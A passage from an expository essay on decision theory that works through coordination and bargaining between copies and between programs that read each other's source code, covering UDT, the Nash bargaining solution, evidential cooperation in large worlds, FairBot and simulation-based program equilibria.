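0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

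The probability that the monster is prepared rises linearly with p, but the expected utility has a p² term because the fight's outcome depends on the policy twice. The best policy fights with probability 1/4 and has an expected utility of 9/16. An agent can't decide whether fighting slightly more often would help unless it has some idea of how often it already fights.

Diffractor's solution gives the agent beliefs about its own policy and has it estimate the effect of a small change. In the surprise game, the slope is 0.5 − 2p, so the agent fights if it thinks it fights less than a quarter of the time, and otherwise takes the safe reward. Suppose a logical inductor supplies these beliefs and predicts the agent well. Its estimate of p can't settle well below 1/4, because the agent would then always fight, or well above 1/4, because the agent would then never fight. The estimate should stay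 close to 1/4, moving slightly above and below it, and these small movements should make the agent fight about a quarter of the time.

This method moves towards a locally optimal policy, and Diffractor accepts that it may miss the best one. He hopes it will do well in practice because real policies have many adjustable parts. Neural network training is similar in that it usually succeeds without a guarantee of finding the best settings. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the method works for copies that have to coordinate.

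We can test the method on Dai's game, where the expected payoff is $10 × (r + s − 2rs) if copy 1 returns A with probability r and copy 2 with probability s. The slope is 10(1 − 2s) for r and 10(1 − 2r) for s. If the agent believes that both probabilities are 0.6, both slopes are −2. If each copy acts only on the sign of its slope, both return B and get nothing. If they instead adjust their probabilities in small steps, the probabilities stay equal and approach 0.5, which gives an expected payoff of $5.

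As with Nesov's slight tilt in M, the method succeeds if both copies start with the same expectations and those expectations make r and s slightly different, such as r = 0.501 and s = 0.499. Small steps then work too, because each one widens the gap between r and s. But if r and s start out equal, the slopes can't separate them.

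## Bargaining between copies that want different things

In Dai's example of two agents who get 5 and 4 if they choose differently, both want to avoid making the same choice, but each wants to be the one who gets 5. The conflict is easier to follow with a wider gap between the prizes. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2, as before, but each copy now cares only about its own money. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. If they choose different letters, the copy that chose A gets $10 and the other gets $4.

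| Policy | Copy 1 gets | Copy 2 gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| AB | $10 | $4 | $7 |
| BA | $4 | $10 | $7 |
| BB | $0 | $0 | $0 |

### Reading the number too early

Suppose each copy reads its number first and then follows the rest of UDT1.1, comparing all four policies by its own payoff. Copy 1 values AB at $10 and BA at $4, so it adopts AB and returns A. Copy 2 values BA at $10 and AB at $4, so it adopts BA and also returns A. Both get nothing. Each copy chose a complete policy, as Dai's revision requires, but they chose different ones because reading the numbers gave them different payoffs to maximise.

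Suppose that neither copy has read its number and each gives itself an even chance of being copy 1. AB is worth 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $4 = $7, and so is BA. The copies break the tie alphabetically, choose AB, and collect $10 and $4.

Copy 2 may wish that the tie had gone the other way, but it has no reason to depart from the policy. Copy 1 is returning A, so if copy 2 returned A as well it would swap its $4 for nothing. It also does better than it could have done without numbers. If both copies receive the same input, all they can share is a probability r of returning A, and each then gets on average

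r(1 − r) × $10 + (1 − r)r × $4 = $14 × r(1 − r).

This is highest at r = 1/2, where it is $3.50. (Copies that each held the other's probability fixed would do worse still. They would settle only when both return A five times in seven, which earns them about $2.86 each.)

In the prisoner's dilemma, twins in numbered rooms who haven't read their numbers will also choose the policy that is best on average, which is to cooperate in both rooms. But once a twin has read her number, she could gain $1,000 by defecting if she holds the other twin's choice fixed. To keep cooperating, she has to act on the preferences she had before she read it.

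In both games, leaving the number unread helps only because it also keeps each copy's separate interests out of the calculation. Suppose Omega had rewritten copy 1 to want money only for copy 1, and copy 2 to want money only for copy 2, before giving them any message. They could then follow the set-aside rule exactly and still adopt AB and BA, because their utility functions would already differ. Under the boundary that Garrabrant and McAllister agreed on, those preferences would count as already processed.

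### Choosing before knowing which copy one will be

The philosopher John Rawls described people choosing the rules of a society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, before they learn their own place in it. Copies that haven't read their numbers are in a similar position, and the $7 figure depends on how they weigh the places they might occupy.

Let p be the weight that the agent gives to being copy 1. AB is then worth 4 + 6p dollars and BA is worth 10 − 6p, so they tie only if p is 1/2. At p = 0.6, AB is worth $7.60 and BA $6.40, so the agent can choose AB without using alphabetical order to break a tie. Evidence doesn't seem able to settle p, because Omega is certain to make both copies and p therefore doesn't measure how likely any history of the world is. UDT assigns values to whole histories, so in UDT p can only express how much the agent cares about each copy's money.

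The calculation also treats a dollar for copy 1 as worth the same as a dollar for copy 2. The copies' preferences alone don't justify this, though it seems harmless for exact copies with money to spend. As Treutlein notes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, so copy 2's preferences don't determine how to weigh its payoffs against copy 1's. If we write copy 2's payoffs as 100 and 40 instead of 10 and 4, AB is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 and BA is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 100 = 52, so the tie disappears even though neither copy's preferences have changed.

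A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows how much the copies can settle without these assumptions. Suppose they want a shared utility function and require only that it rank one prospect at least as high as another whenever both copies do. In the version of the theorem that Treutlein uses, any such function must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. With weights w₁ and w₂, AB is worth 10w₁ + 4w₂ and BA is worth 4w₁ + 10w₂. Both are worth more than AA and BB if either weight is positive, so any compromise of this kind gives the copies different letters.

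The theorem doesn't specify the weights, however, and they are all the copies disagree about. AB is the better choice if w₁ is larger, and BA is better if w₂ is larger. Doubling the odds of being copy 2 changes the weights just as doubling the value of copy 2's dollars would, so even if the copies agree on a fifty-fifty chance, the choice also depends on the relative value of their dollars.

### A game that costs a life either way

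In the discussion under *Functional Side Effects*, Garrabrant imagines that copy 1 will die if the letters match (AA or BB) and copy 2 will die if they differ (AB or BA). Exactly one copy dies under every policy, so an agent that hasn't read its number has an even chance of surviving whichever policy it picks. If it breaks the tie alphabetically, it picks AA, which kills copy 1.

An agent that has read its number is not indifferent. If copy 1 knows that both copies are following AA, it can save itself by returning B. If copy 2 expects this, it can save itself by returning B too, and then copy 1 has a reason to switch back to A. Whatever fixed letters they return, one of them would survive by changing its letter.

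Garrabrant says he would choose at random, so that his other copy couldn't take advantage of him. A copy that tosses an independent fair coin survives with probability 1/2 whatever the other does.

Garrabrant gives the case as an example where an agent shouldn't pretend it hasn't read its number. McAllister's argument for deciding before one's preferences change has little force here, because the earlier preferences rank the options equally, so deciding early gains nothing by their standards. They don't count against Garrabrant's coin either, since exactly one life is also lost if the agent tosses it. An agent whose tie-breaking order happened to put random choice first could adopt it as its policy before reading the number.

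The two views lead to different choices if the survivor also gets a dollar when the letters match. An agent that hasn't read its number then strictly prefers AA or BB, because its chance of surviving is the same as before and it might get the dollar. With either of these, copy 1 is certain to die and copy 2 gets the dollar. By McAllister's reasoning, copy 1 should still make that choice, but by Garrabrant's it should toss the coin.

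The set-aside rule requires this sacrifice however small the prize is. In the game with prizes of $10 and $4, the rule saves both copies from getting nothing, so even the less fortunate one has reason to welcome it. Here, once copy 1 has read its number, the rule gives it nothing it could value. It has to accept that its earlier preferences should still decide what it does.

### Values that point at oneself

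Copies can run the same program, with identically worded values, and still want different things. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Such preferences are *indexical*, meaning that what they favour depends on who has them. Selfish copies also have indexical preferences, because each wants "everything for me" and "me" refers to the copy that has the preference.

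In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The first values only what it perceives, such as its own pleasure. The second has a fixed utility function over states of the world, into which its designer has written a detailed description of the agent. The third starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Dai thinks the second design can't explain human selfishness, because people aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains. Agents of the first and third kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so they would want to change themselves if they could.

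An agent whose concern narrows in this way cares about both copies until it reads its number. It can settle on AB if it picks a policy before then, but if it reads a 1 first, it stops caring about copy 2 and the copies end up with nothing.

Keeping the prior doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a fair coin determines whether one person wakes in Room 1, on heads, or two people wake in Rooms 1 and 2, on tails. Someone then offers the person in Room 1 a ticket that pays $1 on heads. A selfish person who doesn't yet know her room reasons that on tails there is only an even chance that she will be the buyer. At a price of x dollars, a plan to buy the ticket in Room 1 is worth

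0.5 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x/2,

which is positive if the price is below about 67 cents. After learning that she is in Room 1, she no longer cares about whoever might be in Room 2, and the same plan is worth

0.5 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x,

which is positive only below 50 cents. She has kept the probability of heads at 1/2 throughout, as an updateless agent should. Her price has fallen because her preferences changed.

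Dai notes that an AI whose values are narrowing could protect its current values by turning itself into an agent with a fixed copy of them. A person might decide that letting her values change was a mistake and rewind them to an earlier state. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't know whether people should freeze their values, rewind them, or keep a decision theory that looks irrational.

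If the two copies freeze their values after reading their numbers, copy 1 will always want AB and copy 2 will always want BA. If they instead rewind their values to what they were just before reading them, they share a utility function again and can choose one policy.

An egoist who expects Omega to copy her has a reason to become a different kind of agent first. A comment on Dai's post supposes that one of her copies will have to choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, she wants that copy to give up its one unit, but it will keep the unit if it is the same sort of egoist as she is.

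### Two kinds of selfishness

Armstrong shows that even "selfish" can be ambiguous when a person has copies. He uses a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which one person comes into existence if a fair coin lands heads and two identical people do if it lands tails. Each can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. Because he assigns no probability to being one copy or the other, the price a copy should pay depends only on the coin and what she cares about.

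If she cares about the total winnings of everyone who exists, buying at price x is worth 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x, so she should buy below about 67p. If she cares about the average, it is worth 0.5 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x, so she should buy only below 50p.

To deal with selfish agents, Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Either could be the one who exists on heads. If Beauty identifies herself with her body, she doesn't care what happens in a world where only Snow White exists. If she identifies herself with her psychology, she counts whoever exists on heads as herself. Both kinds of Beauty ignore Snow White on tails.

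| World | Probability | Beauty's gain if she identifies with her body | Beauty's gain if she identifies with her psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Buys at any price below | | about 67p | 50p |

Armstrong concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents that can change how they define it will have a motive to do so. He also doubts that a veil of ignorance can cover whether an agent exists at all, which the bodily version would need.

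For agents that care about their copies, he justifies the prices by imagining someone who commits her future copies to those prices. That argument doesn't work for selfish copies, because they don't share one set of preferences. He therefore adds a principle that agents should choose alike in any two situations where their decisions are linked in the same way and lead to the same payoffs. He acknowledges that a follower of CDT could reject this principle, but suggests that selfish agents might treat it as a deal they would all like everyone to accept.

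Beauty and Snow White can accept such a deal easily because they always give the same answer, so neither can profit at the other's expense. The copies playing for $10 and $4 have to give different answers, and one will get more than the other.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Armstrong uses the idea of a *linking* to extend his approach to agents that aren't identical. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of decisions the agents could reach, such as "We will both make the same choice." It is *self-confirming* if two agents who believe it will then make decisions that fit it. In *anthropic decision theory*, an agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises its expected utility assuming the linking holds.

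For the two copies, "We will choose different letters" isn't self-confirming. If both copies believed it, each would expect $10 from A and $4 from B, so both would return A. "Copy 1 will return A and copy 2 will return B" is self-confirming, because it leaves each copy that accepts it only one letter to return. But the reverse assignment is also self-confirming, and each copy prefers a different one.

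Armstrong acknowledges this gap. He writes that his theory is incomplete until someone adds a fair, or at least agreed, way of dividing the gains. The Sleeping Beauty problem doesn't need one, so he assumes that a single method exists and doesn't specify it.

### What one choice is evidence for

Research on *evidential cooperation in large worlds* faces the same gap. The idea is that a large enough universe probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but are too far away to exchange signals with us. If an agent helps promote the others' goals, that is evidence that the others are helping promote its goals too.

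Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* begins with a symmetrical case, a prisoner's dilemma for twenty people who think alike. As with the twins, a player who expects the others to choose as she does should cooperate.

He then considers three players who also think alike but have different cakes and different tastes. They can send each other pieces of cake but can't communicate.

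| Player | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Has now | Has after one possible exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (worth 5) |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry (worth 4) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry (worth 1) | 2 vanilla (worth 2) |

The exchange benefits everyone, but so do infinitely many others. If player 1 sends player 2 some strawberry cake, player 1 can't tell how much vanilla to expect in return. Oesterheld observes that even players with identical algorithms would find it hard to say what their choices correlate with, because none of player 2's actions obviously corresponds to player 1's.

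Treutlein models such cases with *dependency equilibria*, which he takes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share beliefs about how their actions are related. Given those beliefs, each player expects any action she might take to do at least as well as the alternatives. Treutlein proves that if an outcome is at least as good for every player as some Nash equilibrium, it is a dependency equilibrium. Cooperation is therefore possible in a prisoner's dilemma, but there are usually many possible ways to cooperate.

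The game for $10 and $4 has several dependency equilibria. Suppose the copies are almost certain of AB, and each believes that if it returned its other letter, the letters would match. Copy 1 then compares $10 with nothing and copy 2 compares $4 with nothing, so both stick to AB. BA is an equilibrium under the corresponding beliefs. AA is one too, because if each copy is sure that the other will return the same letter, both letters are worth nothing to it, so A is as good as B. Whether the copies get $14 between them or nothing depends on which correlations they believe in, and the definition doesn't favour any of these beliefs.

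### Nash's bargaining solution

Treutlein therefore looks to bargaining theory for a way to choose an outcome. A bargaining problem has a set of feasible outcomes and a *disagreement point*, which is what the players get if they fail to agree. The *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains. With two players, this product is

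(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are the players' payoffs from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs without one. No player may end up below her disagreement payoff.

One reason to use this formula is that it is the only one that satisfies a set of plausible conditions. There must be no way to make someone better off than the solution does without making someone else worse off. The solution must not depend on the players' names or on the scale of their utilities. And removing options that the players weren't going to choose must not change it.

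Suppose both copies get nothing if they fail to agree, and a random signal they can both see selects AB with probability t and BA otherwise. Copy 1 then gets 4 + 6t dollars on average and copy 2 gets 10 − 6t. The product of these averages is 40 when t is 0 or 1 and peaks at 49 when t = 1/2, where each copy averages $7. Multiplying copy 2's utilities by ten makes every product ten times larger, so the best t is still 1/2. Nash's solution therefore doesn't need an exchange rate between the copies' utilities, whereas the unread choice switched to BA after the same change.

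It does need the signal, though. Without one, AB and BA each have a product of 40, and the copies still have to break a tie. (They could let a mathematical fact decide, as long as neither has worked it out yet.)

Treutlein adapts an example from Armstrong to show how the solution divides the gains between unequal players. Alice and Bob live in different universes, and each cares about what happens in both. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goals adds 1 to her utility. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, and spending y units on them in one universe adds √(2y) to his utility. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

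They do better if each spends y units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's. She then gets 15 − 2y and he gets 2√(2y). Any y between 1.25 and 2.5 leaves both at least as well off as before. If Alice and Bob know only that their choices are correlated, they have no reason to pick one value in this range over another. The Nash bargaining solution sets y at about 1.85, which gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84.

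### Deals that leave one side worse off

Oesterheld proposes that cooperating agents all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, and suggests choosing weights that give every utility function the same variance. Treutlein agrees that they must maximise the same sum to avoid wasting possible gains, but objects to this way of setting the weights, using a counterexample in which each of two players has an ordinary action and an alternative.

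| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Alternative | −3 | −1 |
| Alternative | Ordinary | −1 | 3 |
| Alternative | Alternative | −4 | 2 |

The two utility functions already have the same variance, so they get equal weights. The sum is highest when only player 1 takes the alternative, which leaves her worse off than she would be without a compromise. She can't gain from any outcome in the table, so she has no reason to take part.

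An agent that chooses before knowing which player it is reaches the same result. With an even chance of being either player, it values the deal at (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 and the ordinary outcome at 0, so it accepts the deal. Treutlein requires a compromise to benefit every player by her own beliefs, and for updateless players he uses their prior beliefs. The deal meets this requirement if the prior leaves open which player the agent is, but not if the prior already specifies that the agent is player 1. Whether the deal passes therefore depends on what the agent had already processed when it formed its prior.

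Nash's solution rules out deals that leave someone below the disagreement point, but the players have to know that point to use the solution. If copy 1 could count on $3 without an agreement and copy 2 on nothing, the t it selects would rise from 1/2 to 3/4, and copy 1 would average $8.50 and copy 2 $5.50.

Agents in distant universes never negotiate, so there is no failed negotiation to show what the fallback would be. Treutlein considers using a Nash equilibrium as the fallback, but this game has three. If the copies use the equilibrium in which each returns A with probability 5/7, the solution is still $7 each. If they use AB, no outcome is better for both, so copy 1 keeps its $10. He also considers letting the players choose their fallback actions as threats to improve their bargaining positions, and shows that this can lead to an agreement worse than a Nash equilibrium. With more than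 two players, some may do better by leaving the general agreement and making their own.

Even if these questions have answers, the agents need a reason to expect each other to use Nash's formula. Treutlein suggests that it could be a *Schelling point*, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. If an agent looks for a rule with plausible axioms and finds this one, it has some evidence that similar agents will find it too. He calls this an informal judgement about psychology, unsupported by game-theoretic analysis.

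On this proposal, the agents' choices of a *rule* are correlated, and each agent works out its own action from the rule. This is a promising way to handle asymmetry, but it works only if the agents' interests don't affect which rule they find plausible. Copy 1 might favour the rule "the lower number returns A" while copy 2 favours "the higher number returns A", in which case both would return A and get nothing.

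## Bargaining between programs that read each other

Most parties to a bargain aren't copies of one program, but in 2010 Nesov argued that their decisions can be logically correlated without identical code. If player 1 models player 2 while player 2 models player 1, then player 1 finds its own decision inside its model of player 2. It can take account of this whether or not their programs are alike, and exact copies are the simplest case.

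Dai replied that he didn't see how this mutual prediction could work at all, and asked Nesov to show how it would solve the numbered-copies game. Nesov later conceded part of the point. He could see how an agent controls both of its copies before either observes anything, but not how a copy that has read a 1 could control the copy that has read a 2. He still expected a solution, because the same problem can arise between two agents that have nothing in common.

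McAllister pointed out that different programs, unlike exact copies, may not even share an order for symbols. Suppose Omega labels the players ♠ and ♣, and each follows the rule "whoever's label comes first takes A". If the ♠ player's program puts ♠ first and the ♣ player's program puts ♣ first, both take A and get nothing.

He thought this problem would disappear if each agent could read the other's source code. Reading would reveal the mismatch, but if each program then switched to the other's order, both would take B. They also need a rule about whose order to use. For example, they could treat the two source codes as numbers and use the order in the smaller one, provided both programs contain this rule.

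### Submitting a program instead of an action

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns an action. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld dates the idea to about 1984 and says that researchers have reinvented it several times since. The early papers all found the same program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, two players who submit this program get $1,000,000 each. If only one player submits it, it defects and the other player gets at most $1,000.

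This program only checks whether the other player is a copy, without predicting anything, and the check is fragile. An extra space in one program makes both defect, as Oesterheld points out. So does rewriting the rule in one program as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which means the same thing.

Tennenholtz also proves a much more general result, of the kind game theorists call a *folk theorem*. A player's *minimax* payoff is the lowest that the other players can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. Tennenholtz shows that program equilibria can produce every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least her minimax payoff, and no other combinations.

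To prove it, he has all the players submit the same text, which lists a strategy for each of them. Each program checks whether the others match it. If they do, it follows the strategy listed for its player's number. If one player has submitted something else, the other programs hold her to her minimax payoff, so she gains nothing by deviating.

This text wins Dai's game when its list is "A for number 1, B for number 2". Like UDT1.1, it fixes a whole policy before it looks up the number. But somebody had to choose that list, and both players had to submit it.

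### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that can cooperate with programs unlike itself. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, using Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no other program can exploit it.

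When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. *Löb's theorem*, proved by the logician Martin Löb, settles which one happens. The notation □φ means "there is a proof of φ". The theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, meaning "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it also proves φ.

Suppose two FairBots, possibly written differently, play each other. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

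1. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B, so □B → A. Similarly, □A → B. Both facts follow from the source code, so Peano arithmetic proves them.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
3. By step 1, □A and □B together imply A and B. Peano arithmetic therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B".

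The proofs that the two programs are looking for therefore exist. Both programs find them, and both cooperate.

A real program can't search forever, but it can check every proof up to some length k. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two copies of this limited FairBot cooperate once k is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since used Lean, a language for verifying proofs by computer, to check results about such limited programs (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

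FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues' alternative, PrudentBot, therefore cooperates only if it also finds a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the other program defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against the program that always cooperates.

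Programs can therefore predict each other without sharing code, and we can apply this to the game that Dai asked about. Suppose number 1's program returns A if it can prove that number 2's returns B, and number 2's program returns B if it can prove that number 1's returns A. The same four steps show that they return A and B respectively, even if two strangers wrote them.

But this works only if both strangers were aiming for AB. Suppose instead that number 2's programmer was aiming for BA. Each program then returns A if it can prove that the other returns B, and otherwise returns B. To prove that the other returns B, it would have to prove that the other's search for a proof fails. If Peano arithmetic could prove that such a search fails, it could also prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Neither program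 finds a proof, so both return B and get nothing. Mutual prediction can replace identical code, but it doesn't determine whether the programs end up at AB or BA.

### Running the other program

A program could also run the other's source code to see what it does. If both programs do this, each run starts another and they never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the other player, and copies the opponent's move. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

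When two of these programs meet, the chain of runs continues until one of them cooperates without looking. The program that started that run copies it, and so on back up the chain, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 runs on average, and it exceeds 100 about 0.6% of the time. A program that always defects meets cooperation only 5% of the time. It therefore earns

0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000,

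far less than the $1,000,000 it could have had by cooperating.

This approach suits programs that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. But it fails with three players if ε is small, because each run may start two more, and runs then multiply faster than they end.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) solves this by giving each program a list of random numbers. A program's depth is how many numbers come before the first one below ε. At depth zero, the program acts immediately. At any other depth, it runs all the programs with the start of the list removed, which puts them at smaller depths, so the process ends. The runs resemble the rounds of a repeated game, and a program can punish a player who defected in an earlier round.

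If all the programs see the same list, these simulations can support nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz's copy-checking can. Cooper and colleagues prove that any feasible payoffs are possible in equilibrium if every player gets strictly more than her minimax payoff. This includes payoffs that depend on a shared signal, such as the $7 each that copies can average by using a random signal to choose between AB and BA.

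If each program has only a private list, the result is weaker. Cooper and colleagues still prove a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. They also prove that the theorem fails for some other games, even for a much broader class of programs that use the others' code only by running it.

The counterexample involves three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. With a shared list, the threat that two pirates will hire lawyers is enough to keep everyone cooperating.

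With private lists, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4, based on a single random number that stays fixed throughout its run. The other two programs each simulate pirate 1 with different random numbers, so each simulation shows a defection at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other. They both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, so pirate 1 averages at least 10.75 pieces. If they punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 pieces pirate 1 gets from cooperating.

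### Incompatible demands

Folk theorems show that reading source code makes more agreements possible but doesn't rule out any of the old outcomes. As Duclaux and colleagues note, if two actions form a Nash equilibrium, then so do two programs that ignore their input and always take those actions. So mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is still an equilibrium, alongside the cooperative ones.

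Suppose two programs have to divide $10. Each asks for an amount. If the requests total $10 or less, each gets what it asked for; otherwise both get nothing. Either program can ensure that the other gets nothing by asking for all $10, so the folk theorem allows every division from 10–0 to 0–10.

Now suppose program 1 always requests $6 and program 2 always requests $5. The requests total $11, so both get nothing. Each program has the other's source code and could compute this outcome in advance, but neither contains an instruction to request less.

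Sensible people could write these programs. Suppose programmer 1 thinks that if her program insists on $6, program 2 will back down and accept $4 with probability y. Insisting is then worth an expected $6y to her, and asking for $5 gets her $5 for certain, so she insists if y is above 5/6. Programmer 2 insists on $5 rather than settling for $4 if he thinks program 1 will back down with a probability above 4/5. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies *subjective equilibria* of this kind, in which each program is the best choice given its programmer's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

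The programmers could make their programs more flexible. Following an example in DiGiovanni and colleagues, suppose a flexible program accepts what is left if the other program makes an unconditional demand, and otherwise makes its usual demand.

| | Program 2 always asks for $5 | Program 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 always asks for $6 | $0, $0 | $6, $4 |
| Program 1 is flexible | $5, $5 | $0, $0 |

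Two flexible programs also fail, because each gives way only to an unconditional demand and neither makes one. The programmers are in much the same position as the copies who could get $10 and $4. They have to make different choices from each other, but they disagree about who should give way. If both programs used the Nash bargaining solution, each would demand $5, but the programmers would first have to agree on that rule.

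### Making a clash less costly

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can *renegotiate*. Each keeps its original demand as a default. When it meets another program of this kind, it works out the outcome their defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, they adopt that improvement. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

For example, suppose two AI assistants are choosing a time for their employers, Ann and Ben, to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, slot 2 is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Not meeting is worth nothing to either. If each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite slot, Ann and Ben don't meet. If the assistants are programs that renegotiate, they could choose slot 3 instead.

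Ann loses nothing by submitting such a program if she is certain that no other program will punish hers for being willing to renegotiate. But the programs now have to specify the same improvement, which is another coordination problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a set of improvements, and this set can depend on what the other program accepts. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap.

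They prove that, under similar assumptions, players always have programs that they like at least as well as any others and that guarantee each player a certain minimum. This minimum is what she gets in the efficient outcome she likes least, where an outcome is *efficient* if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Ann and Ben are each guaranteed 1. The copies playing for $10 and $4 would each be guaranteed $4 on average if they could randomise together. In the division of $10, however, 10–0 and 0–10 are both efficient, so the guaranteed minimum is zero and the programs that insist on $6 and $5 may still get nothing.

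Another approach still lets the players clash but makes clashing less harmful. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), the players commit to real actions that depend on the result of a *token game*, which they then play by only announcing moves. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), they can also pay each other. One example is a version of Chicken, in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves.

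| Player 1, player 2 | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged. They should therefore play as before, and no outcome is worse for either of them. They don't need to agree on who would have swerved. The improvement is possible because player 2 has another real action, conceding, in which player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets nothing. Player 2 would never normally concede, but if the announcements are "dare" and "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 transfers 3 of the 8 to player 2 in return.

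Token games can't help with the division of $10. Splits of $6 and $4 and of $5 and $5 are both efficient, so no change to either can make one player better off without hurting the other. The token game must therefore leave the payoffs from both splits unchanged, and a rescaling of the form mv + b that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, including the zeros. Payments between the players don't alter this, because they can't raise the total above $10. The 2026 paper avoids the difficulty by adding an outsider, who buys a contract from the players that pays according to how the token game ends. With the outsider, improvements exist in almost every game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total.

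### Reading the source code

All of these programs have to use the other's source code, and they do so in different ways.

| Program | What it does with the other's source code | What the other program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker | Compares it with its own text | Identical text |
| FairBot | Searches for a proof about its output | An output that FairBot can prove |
| Oesterheld's simulator | Usually runs it and copies the result | To finish running and cooperate |

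Each program receives the other program's source code as input, so it is a policy that gives an output for every source code it might receive. An agent can follow the set-aside rule by choosing this policy before it reads the other's code, but the policy must still include a response to that code. If the policy depended only on the agent's own number, 1 or 2, the agent would have to either cooperate with every opponent in the prisoner's dilemma or defect against every opponent, and it would lose the cooperation that FairBot achieves.

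With two actions and source codes of only 20 bits, there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 such policies, far too many to compare one by one. FairBot and the others avoid this comparison by using a short rule that covers every case.

An agent has a good reason to choose its policy before reading the other program. If it first reads "always ask for $6" and then looks for its best reply, it will ask for $4. Anyone who expects this has a motive to commit to demanding $6 first. An agent that chooses its policy beforehand can decide to refuse such demands, in the hope that fewer people will make them. However, the set-aside rule doesn't determine which demands the agent should refuse. The program that insists on $6 and the one that insists on $5 could both come from agents that chose a complete policy before reading the other's code.

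## Facts the agent computes and the timing of the choice

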